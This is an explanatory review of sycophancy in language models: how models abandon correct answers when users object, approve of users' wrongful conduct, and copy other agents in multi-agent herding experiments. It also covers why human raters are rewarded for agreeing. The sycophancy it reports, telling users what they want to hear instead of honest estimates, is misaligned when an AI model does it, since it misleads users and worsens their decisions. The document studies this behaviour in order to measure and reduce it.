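A chatbot that drops from 95% to 50% has moved by 2.94 in log-odds, when the pharmacist's opinion warranted a move of 1.39, so the excess is 1.56. Ye and colleagues credit Katherine Atwell and others with a definition of this kind, which compares a model's shift with that of a Bayesian who has seen the same evidence. Cheng and Reshidi similarly compare a report with the model's honest estimate. Researchers can use such a definition on questions with no known answer, and it does not count honest mistakes as sycophancy. But they have to decide how much evidence the user's opinion provides. If the pharmacist is repeating a web page that the chatbot has already read, the warranted shift is close to zero.

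Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated a model's firmness from its susceptibility to the user. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from different stages of training, and measured the probability of each answer before and after adding a claim that named another option. Even base models, which have not been trained as assistants, gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This resembles proper deference, but a sensible ranking of sources does not prove that the shifts are the right size.

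The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. Base models mostly kept their correct answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model, at every level of initial certainty. When the objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up answers they were confident in almost as often as answers they were unsure of. Evidence should overturn weak beliefs more often than strong ones, so these models seem to have complied with the objection instead of weighing it as evidence.

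*Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the stance implied by the user's prompt. Among the latest models from each company, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from essentially zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. All 18 models tested became much more likely to go along with doubtful claims when the prompt was an instruction.

Even proper deference can mislead a user who does not allow for it. In the example where the chatbot's own evidence made A 95% likely, combining that evidence with the pharmacist's correctly lowers the probability to 83%. If the pharmacist then treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence and combines it with their original opinion, they count that opinion twice and put A at only 54%. A chatbot could prevent this by stating the probability based on its own evidence alone.

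### Pay for matching the boss

The economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explained how an employer who doesn't want flattery could still create an incentive to agree. Robin Hanson's blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the model plainly. A boss needs an estimate of some quantity and wants an employee to work hard on it. The boss will never learn the true value and can only compare the employee's estimate with their own rough one. Paying the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate rewards careful work, because a careful employee and a reasonably well-informed boss will tend to agree, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks.

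Suppose the employee's evidence suggests that a project will cost €100,000, and a remark in the corridor suggests that the boss's estimate is €140,000. The employee's evidence has an error variance of 1, the boss's estimate has an error variance of 4, and the remark reflects the boss's estimate with a further error variance of 5. All the errors are independent, and nobody has other information. As evidence about the cost, the remark has a total error variance of 9, so the employee should give it a weight of 1/10, which makes the employee's best estimate €104,000. As evidence about the boss's estimate, the remark should get a weight of 1/2, so an employee whose pay falls with the squared distance from that estimate will report €120,000.

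If the boss states an opinion, the employee can repeat it, and the report then contains no information about the cost. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its employees honest, even though they will then work less hard. The desire to conform also makes centralised decisions more likely. Hanson objects that bosses in this model should conceal their opinions, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make theirs known. He suggests that such bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

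Chatbot users often state their opinions in their questions, and raters who cannot check an answer are in much the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model. The resulting incentive to agree differs from reputational herding because it rewards agreement itself. An employee paid for matching the boss's opinion would agree even if nobody drew conclusions about the employee's ability.

### Preference data and the stages of training

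The evidence that people prefer answers matching the user's views dates from the early chatbots. Mrinank Sharma and others found it in a public set of human comparisons between answers and reported it in Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). They had first found that five AI assistants behaved sycophantically in four kinds of writing task.

Such a preference does not always reward sycophancy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three sets of human preferences. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so:

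| Source of preferences | Equally agreeable | Margin for agreement, all claims | Margin for agreement, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 39.6% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 51.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 69.8% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they like better, voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims. A developer who trains on such votes would reward sycophancy on moral questions.

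Shapira and colleagues showed that preference training can amplify even a modest preference for agreement, but most sycophancy may begin earlier. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models, using three benchmarks. By the end of instruction training, in which models learn from examples of good answers, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after instruction training and then changed little.

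These results conflict with the view of 89% of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey, who regarded learning from preferences as the primary cause of sycophancy. But the results don't rule out an effect of approval. People who write or select example answers may choose agreeable ones, and a company that trains heavily on users' ratings may get a different result from the developers of these small models.

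OpenAI had used such ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Ye and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models had until then treated sycophancy mainly as agreement with users' positions, whereas the company described the faulty update as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released that August. In tests with ELEPHANT, GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic when it gave personal advice, perhaps because training a model to withstand factual objections does little to stop it approving of a user's conduct.

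### Approval of users' conduct

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions across three sets of messages. The models approved in 51% of cases on average for 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and in 47% of cases when users described harmful actions such as deception or forgery. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers did. The wording leaves it unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%.

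These rates count only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, and the typical model gave only 885 such answers to the ordinary requests. The Reddit verdicts may also reflect the norms of one online community, although Cheng and colleagues found similar results using judgments from paid raters.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people thought they were at fault, and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants who received sycophantic answers rated themselves more in the right than those who received critical ones, by 62% and 43% in the first two experiments and by 25% in the third. They were also less willing to apologise or make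 amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

One experiment also varied the tone of the answer. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, so the answer's approval mattered more than its tone. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system did not weaken its influence, although they trusted it less than advice they thought a person had written.

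Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If users mistake approval for independent judgment, their ratings will reward a chatbot for repeating their views. The company would then have the same incentive as the employee in Prendergast's model.

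### Decisions after sycophantic advice

Cheng and colleagues compared approving advice with disapproving advice, so their experiments do not show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with 1,510 participants and 30 decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast a company's earnings. Each participant faced ten of these decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for a few minutes to one of two versions of a chatbot. The ordinary version was meant to resemble ChatGPT, and the other was told to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

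The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered participants in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

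Information seems to be the main reason for the convergence. Participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and their choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. A chatbot that devotes 38% of its points to the other side may still mention something the user had overlooked. Sycophancy reduced this benefit. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, not significantly different from zero.

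The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot can leave people better informed than they would be without it and still make them less willing to apologise than a more critical chatbot would. The studies also cover different subjects, and most people have more pride at stake in a quarrel than in an earnings forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann note that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity.

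Their findings on what users want are harder to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues'. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was only marginally significant. People may prefer some agreement to open criticism but lose interest when it becomes excessive. That would limit a company's incentive to increase sycophancy but give it no reason to remove what is already there.

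### Asking instead of telling

In Prendergast's model, a boss can get a more honest report by hiding their own opinion. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy for chatbots in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether they affirmed or denied the claim, and in whether they began with "I" or "the user". Two AI graders scored the responses of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

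Responses to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points out of 15. Sycophancy rose with the user's apparent certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced", and was somewhat higher when the statement was in the first person. Part of the gap between questions and statements is built into the measure, because a response cannot agree with an opinion the user has not expressed.

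The tests of remedies are more informative, because the user had stated an opinion in every case. Dubois and colleagues compared three ways of handling these statements with a control in which the model simply responded. Their statistical model puts sycophancy on a log-odds scale, so exponentiating the difference between two estimates shows how much a remedy reduces the odds of a response scoring above any given level:

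| Handling of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy | Odds of a higher score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | – |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 1.9 times lower |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | 0.16 | 2.6 times lower |
| A separate model rewrites it and passes on the question | −0.55 | 5.4 times lower |

Rewriting the statement as a question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and worked best when the answering model received only the question. Users can get much of the benefit by asking "Is X true?" instead of saying that they believe X. The remedy has a drawback when the user is knowledgeable, because removing the pharmacist's opinion also removes the evidence it contains. Dubois and colleagues tested only single exchanges on topics without clear answers, and used two of the tested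 models as graders. The remedy may be less effective in longer conversations, where users tend to reveal their views.

### Agreement between chatbots, disagreement between users

Sycophancy makes different chatbots agree when the same person consults them, and makes each chatbot give different answers to people with different opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models suggests this could be widespread. They sent opening messages for all 30 tasks, one for each leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. A user who asked another chatbot for a second opinion would therefore tend to hear more support for the leaning they had expressed to the first.

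A simple example shows what this does to the value of agreement. Suppose four chatbots have independent signals about a yes-or-no question, each right 70% of the time. A user thinks "yes" is 60% likely and tells all four. If a chatbot's signal contradicts the user, it goes along with the user half the time. The table compares these chatbots with honest ones:

| | Honest chatbots | Sycophantic chatbots |
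|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four agree with a user who is right | 24% | 52% |
| Chance that all four agree with a user who is wrong | 0.8% | 18% |
| Warranted belief in "yes" after all four agree | 98% | 81% |

A user who assumes the chatbots are honest will be 98% sure when they should be 81% sure. Disagreement still counts in full, as it did with the scout who sometimes went along with the favourite. If three chatbots agree and one disagrees, the disagreement slightly outweighs the three agreements, so the user's belief should fall from 60% to 59%.

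If a second user, who leans towards "no", consults the same chatbots, each chatbot's signal will contradict one of the two users. Half the time, the chatbot will then give them opposite answers, each matching the user's own leaning. Two different chatbots give the same answer 67% of the time when one user asks both, assuming that such users are right 60% of the time, but only 40% of the time when they answer users with opposite leanings. For honest chatbots the figure is 58% in both cases. The user's opinion has the same effect as the sunshine that made Dietrich and Spiekermann's jurors think well of a defendant, except that the opinion differs from user to user.

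The pattern does not prove sycophancy, because all four chatbots should move towards a user who has good evidence and should give different advice to people who want different things. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that researchers can account for users' different goals by varying their stated preferences and beliefs independently. This reveals how much the advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can change those facts.

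The pattern can arise even when the user states no opinion. Many chatbots keep a profile of the user or remember earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Someone who wants independent second opinions should therefore withhold their own view and turn off any memory that might reveal it.

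## Human raters who are rewarded for agreeing

Users can keep a chatbot from echoing their opinions by withholding them, but the model still has the preferences it learned in training from raters who compared its answers. A company generally asks raters to compare two answers because it doesn't already know which is better, so it usually checks a rater's choice against someone else's. This gives raters who want to keep their jobs a reason to pick the answer that others are likely to pick.

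### How developers choose raters

A company can compare a rater's choices with those of other raters or its own researchers, or with the answers to hidden test questions. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers hired raters through the contractor Scale AI and gave it about 100 example comparisons of their own. They found that many pairs of answers were so similar that neither was clearly better, and the resulting low agreement made quality control difficult.

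A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI reported that raters chose the same summary as the researchers about 73% of the time and the same summary as each other 72% of the time. If two people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1−p)²

Agreement of 72% therefore corresponds to raters who are right about 83% of the time. When several raters judged the same comparison, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time. Independent raters of this quality would have produced 78% if all comparisons were equally hard. These figures give little sign of a bias that the raters shared and the researchers lacked, but they cannot reveal one that both groups held. OpenAI also tried leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement, but this did not help.

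For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI selected raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates ranked answers by quality and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. They set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement and also scored candidates' own answers to delicate prompts. By the formula above, a candidate who is right 80% of the time will agree with equally accurate researchers only 68% of the time and so could fail, while a less careful candidate who shared the researchers' tastes might pass.

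*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria for screening raters. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

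Whether agreement is a good test depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes among raters who apply the designers' judgment to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who represent the public. OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were training the model on their own preferences, so it made sense to hire people who agreed with them. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks defeats that purpose by dismissing people who disagree.

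Developers now publish less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documents for six families of models and found few details of how companies select and train raters. OpenAI's 2022 paper mentions about 40 contractors, and the company's later reports add nothing on the subject. More recent information comes from journalists. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies using written guides. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. The contractors mentioned dismissals for using AI but not for disagreeing with colleagues, so it is unclear how much agreement affects a rater's job at OpenAI today.

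### An equilibrium in which nobody reports the truth

Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, asked what happens when a company judges workers only by comparing their answers with one another. In their model, each item has a true label Y. Informed workers receive a signal I that depends on Y. All workers, informed or not, also have a prejudice U, which is unrelated to Y. In terms of mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent and positive otherwise,

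information(Y; U) = 0 and information(Y; I) > 0

The workers label the items simultaneously, without seeing one another's answers. Each worker wants the company to classify them as informed. Any worker can report the prejudice or pick a label at random according to the known overall frequencies, and an informed worker can also report the signal.

Della Penna and Reid consider every method of classification that works when most workers are informed and honest and the rest answer at random. They find three equilibria, meaning situations in which no worker can gain by changing strategy alone:

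- Everyone answers at random. No label is more likely than another to make a worker look informed, so nobody has a reason to change. This equilibrium is fragile, because two workers who switch to the prejudice are enough to draw the others after them.
- Informed workers are honest and uninformed workers answer at random. The method then works largely as intended.
- Everyone reports the prejudice. An informed worker who reported honestly would match the others less often and look uninformed.

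No statistical method can remove the third equilibrium by analysing the labels alone. Suppose all the workers are informed and honest in one case, and in another they all report a prejudice that produces labels with the same distribution. The company receives the same data in both cases, so it must reach the same verdict. If it accepts the workers, it is wrong in the second case, and if it rejects them, it is wrong in the first.

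This is closer to reputational herding than to an informational cascade, because workers suppress their signals to look competent and nobody sees an earlier choice. Unlike in reputational herding, the common view can be anything workers can coordinate on, even if nobody honestly expects it to be true. Della Penna and Reid give the example of teaching assistants who mark the same exams separately, expect a reward for agreement, and suspect that the others favour neat handwriting.

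The formal model differs from this example because it gives each worker a separate draw of the prejudice, and reporting one's own draw is not always the best way to match other people's. The argument avoids this problem when everyone sees the same cue, as the assistants do with handwriting.

### A preference for longer answers

Length is another cue that everyone can see. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers in which the longer one is better exactly half the time. A rater who reads both carefully picks the better answer 80% of the time, and raters' errors are independent. The company pays a bonus whenever a rater's choice matches that of a randomly selected colleague. The table shows how often each strategy earns the bonus:

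| What the other raters do | Careful, honest choice | Always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| All choose honestly | 68% | 50% |
| Half choose honestly, half pick the longer answer | 59% | 75% |
| All pick the longer answer | 50% | 100% |

A rater who is rewarded for agreeing does best by being honest if colleagues are honest. But once the rater expects more than about 26% of colleagues to pick the longer answer, the rater does better by picking it too. This is true even if nobody believes that longer answers are better. Picking the longer answer is also less work, because the rater doesn't have to read the answers.

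The company would have trouble recognising the problem, because agreement would rise from 68% to 100% as raters moved from honest answers to the shared cue. A manager who measured quality by agreement would see an improvement, even though the choices would end up containing no information about which answer was better.

Della Penna and Reid do not show which equilibrium real workers would reach, but they suggest experiments to find out. They conjecture that, with equal numbers of informed and uninformed workers, workers are more likely to settle on whichever is more predictable, the prejudice or the honest signal. Length is perfectly predictable in this example, so their conjecture implies that the bad equilibrium is more likely.

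### Test questions with known answers

Checking raters against a small set of known answers favors honest raters over prejudiced ones. Suppose the company hides 20 comparisons with known answers among several hundred ordinary ones. It picks them at random, so in each one the longer answer has an even chance of being the better one. It pays bonuses for agreement only to raters who get at least 14 of the 20 right. An honest rater passes 91% of the time, and one who always picks the longer answer passes 6% of the time. Even if all their colleagues pick the longer answer, honest raters now earn 46% of the maximum bonus on average, compared with 6% for raters who do the same as their colleagues.

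Della Penna and Reid point out that a company can judge workers without testing all of them directly. Once it has identified some honest workers, it can use their answers to judge others who labelled the same items, and then use those workers to judge still others. If the company already knows the answers to enough items, honesty becomes the best strategy for an informed worker whatever the others do. Knowing the prejudice can also be enough, because a company that suspects a preference for length can look for raters who almost always pick the longer answer.

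The test fails if raters can recognise it, because they can then read carefully only when it counts. In Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the theory implies that test questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. It also shows why monitoring is harder than ordinary statistics would suggest. If raters' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would fall exponentially as the company added questions. But raters who know that a long test is reliable can afford to work only just hard enough to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to

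1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues gave 90 people recruited through the website Prolific two kinds of test question. Some were ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear answer, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers then compared how accurately people who got every test question right and people who missed at least one did the rest of the work. The gap was larger with the ordinary-looking questions, so these were better at finding careful raters. The experiment does not show that paying people for passing would have made them more careful.

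Liu and colleagues' method of choosing questions could also reintroduce a prejudice. They used a reward model trained on human preferences and selected the comparisons for which its predictions were most certain. On most of the datasets they examined, the most certain tenth of its predictions matched human choices more than 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model recovers people's true preferences. But if earlier raters had favoured length, a reward model trained on their choices would make very certain predictions about pairs in which one answer was much longer. Those pairs would then be used to test new raters, who would have to share the prejudice to pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could screen the questions afterwards, which would help if the experts checked the answers against independent evidence.

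The same problem arises when the "known" answers are only the researchers' opinions. Coyne notes that such labels test whether raters conform to the designers' views. They can stop raters from using length to coordinate their ratings, but they replace that prejudice with whatever prejudices the designers have.

### Payments that need no known answers

Economists have designed payments meant to reward honesty when the correct answers aren't known. Paying raters for agreement doesn't reliably reward honesty, even when everyone else is honest. Suppose raters check individual answers for faults, 10% of answers are faulty, and each rater judges correctly 80% of the time. Because faults are rare, when a rater sees one, there is only a 31% chance that the answer is really faulty and a 38% chance that a colleague will report a fault. A rater paid for matching that colleague should therefore report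 no fault.

The peer-prediction method of Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser corrects for this. The company treats each report as a forecast of what a colleague will say. A report of "faulty" counts as a forecast that the colleague will report a fault with probability 38%, and a report of "sound" as a forecast of 22%. The company then pays for the accuracy of the forecast, for example with

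payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the colleague reports a fault and 0 otherwise. If colleagues are honest, a rater who has seen a fault expects 0.76 from reporting it and 0.73 from hiding it. Honesty pays, though by a small margin. To calculate the forecasts, the company has to know how common faults are and how accurate its raters are.

Honesty is still only one possible equilibrium. If every colleague says "sound" regardless of the evidence, a rater earns 0.95 by saying the same and 0.85 by reporting a fault. Raters who could coordinate would prefer this dishonest equilibrium to the honest one, which pays 0.81 on average.

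Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the company to know these probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The rater's own answer then scores

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The formula favours answers that are more common than people expected. In the example, raters who see a fault predict that 38% of their colleagues will report one, and raters who see none predict 22%. If the answer really is faulty, 80% of a large group will report a fault, although the average prediction is only 34%, and "faulty" scores about 0.85. Before the results are in, a rater who has seen a fault can expect a score of 0.13 from reporting it and −0.31 from saying "sound".

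This method has uninformative equilibria too. Suppose all the raters say "sound" nine times in ten, whatever they see, and correctly predict that the others will do the same. Each answer is then as common as predicted, so the logarithm is zero for both answers and an honest rater gains nothing. These payments can make honesty worthwhile among raters who expect honesty from one another. Scoring raters against known answers rewards honesty even when everyone else is following a prejudice.

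### Consensus meetings and inconsistent ratings

Raters of Google's AI have described direct pressure to agree. For a Guardian article of September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reproduces the article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that other raters judged the same cases after she submitted her ratings. If the ratings differed, the raters held "consensus meetings". She said that in these meetings "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such a group. Bansal also reports that collaboration can improve accuracy.

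Other conditions at GlobalLogic may have made raters easier to sway. One rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating a response of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Another said he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing the subjects. Raters with little time or knowledge have weak signals of their own, so they lose less by following a colleague or an obvious cue. GlobalLogic's raters also had reason to worry about their jobs, because the company had been laying off raters since the start of the year.

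Google replied that the ratings are one of many sources of data that help it measure how well its systems work, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The ratings could still have an indirect effect, because a company may use such measurements to decide which version of a model to release or what to fix. The account of the meetings comes from one rater and doesn't include how often the person who gave way had been right. But if only the revised ratings remain in the data, measured agreement will be higher than the agreement the raters reached on their own.

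People's ratings can be unstable even when they work alone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how the same person scored identical or similar material in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100, then gave a differently worded request for the same thing a score of 0. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The paper's broader figure of 36% inconsistency in this dataset is weaker evidence because it includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful.

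Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests, since these raters tended to find requests less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction. But the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be partly arithmetical, because a person who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistency also cannot show that a rater is reporting honest judgments, since a company that kept only consistent raters would retain such a person, along with anyone who always followed a simple rule such as preferring the longer answer.

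None of these studies isolates reputational herding in people who rate language models. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency, Liu and colleagues tested ways of finding careful raters, and the Guardian's interviews concern pressure in meetings. Researchers could test for herding by paying some raters for matching their colleagues and others for matching known answers on the same comparisons, then checking whether the first group relied more on length. For now, the argument that raters herd for the sake of their reputations rests on their incentives and on evidence from other professions.

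### How one prejudice reaches several models

A few bad raters usually do little harm if the rest are honest, because the honest raters outvote them. One person who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, and doubted that it mattered much among hundreds of other raters. But a prejudice that many raters share does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the usual methods treat each choice as a noisy sample of one stable preference, so that more choices bring the estimate closer to it. If something pushes many raters in the same direction, extra choices only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong preference.

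Della Penna and Reid suggest that people may expect a foreign word to mean whatever it sounds like in their own language. For example, the German word *eventuell* means "possibly" but sounds like "eventually". Suppose half the raters' choices between these translations follow the sound, and the other half are honest judgments that are right 80% of the time. Raters then prefer "eventually" in 60% of comparisons (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). In the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong translation then scores higher than the right one by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 points.

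Suppose two developers train separate models on such scores. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with λ set to 2, the odds of the wrong translation rise by a factor of exp(2 × 0.41), or about 2.25. If each model gave the wrong translation 30% of the time before training, each will give it 49% of the time afterwards. The chance that both give it rises from 9% to 24%, although neither model has access to the other's answers. A user who gets "eventually" from both chatbots may take the match as confirmation.

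This can happen even if the two developers hired different people, because raters in separate workforces can respond to the same cue. There are also direct connections, since some raters work for several companies and companies can reuse one another's data. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic's 2022 work benefited from OpenAI's roughly 180,000 published comparisons of summaries. Anthropic then published about 160,000 comparisons of its own, which other developers can use. It had also first trained its reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so those communities' preferences entered the process before any paid rater made a choice.

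If several raters secretly ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will tend to agree without having judged the answers themselves, and the model they are training will learn the chatbot's preferences. Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove bias. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) reports a warning in Google's guidance that AI judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar and formatting.

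Testing may not reveal any of this if the testers share the raters' bias. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices had trained it. Good results would show that the model had learned to satisfy those people, but not that their judgments were right. Comparing two companies' models has the same problem. If the judges favour answers that sound right, both models can score well on questions they both get wrong.

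## Language models that copy other advisers

Raters can give two companies' models the same prejudice even if neither model is shown the other's answers. But models are increasingly shown each other's answers, because developers build systems in which several models debate a question or check one another's work, and users paste one chatbot's answer into another. A model may repeat an answer it has been shown for any of three reasons.

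Other advisers' answers may be evidence about which option is correct. Suppose a model is right on 75% of four-option questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options. Its answer multiplies the odds of the option it names over any other by 0.75/0.083, or 9. If the model has chosen A and one equally good adviser chooses B, the two answers cancel out. If four such advisers with independent errors all choose B, the odds favour B by 9³, or 729 to 1, and the model should switch. If the four have all repeated one source, they count as a single adviser, and A and B are still equally likely.

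A model may also have learned to defer. Training rewards models for using what is in the prompt, and this habit may extend to answers that deserve no weight. Finally, a model may copy the majority because it predicts that its judge will compare their answers. Only this last reason is reputational. It should make a model copy more when it predicts that someone will judge its answer, while the other two should apply even without a judge.

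### The Music Lab experiment with language models

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people sampled 48 unfamiliar songs online and downloaded the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 13 language models. It used 48 newly generated songs, to reduce the risk that a model's training data had already shown which were popular, and presented only their titles and lyrics. Each model was run as thousands of separate agents, each assigned an age, gender, country and taste in music. An agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Agents took turns, and in some conditions they saw how many recommendations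 each song already had.

The researchers ran 17 separate populations, or "worlds", for each model. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. In each of the other 16 worlds, 720 agents saw the counts beside the song titles. Eight of these worlds had weak influence, with songs listed in random order, and eight had strong influence, with songs listed from most to least recommended. This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The counts in every world started at zero, so differences between worlds with the same model and conditions show how much the outcome depended on the first few choices.

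To measure the effect of influence, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, p(i), with its share in the independent world, p_ind(i), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × ln [p(i) / p_ind(i)]

D is zero if the shares match. If two songs were equally popular in the independent world, shares of 60% and 40% under influence would give a D of 0.020, and shares of 80% and 20% would give 0.193.

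The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the difference in shares. In the two-song example, tripling the shift from 10 to 30 percentage points multiplies the divergence by almost ten.

People also recovered from a misleading start better than the language models did. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, later downloads matched the independent ranking of the songs more closely than earlier ones did. Under strong influence, the average rank correlation between people's downloads and that ranking rose from 0.575 to 0.660. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. For all 13 models under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity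 better than its independent appeal did. A longer run might have corrected these early leads.

More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, although the second narrowly missed statistical significance. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, whereas that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, was more than eight times as large. But models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

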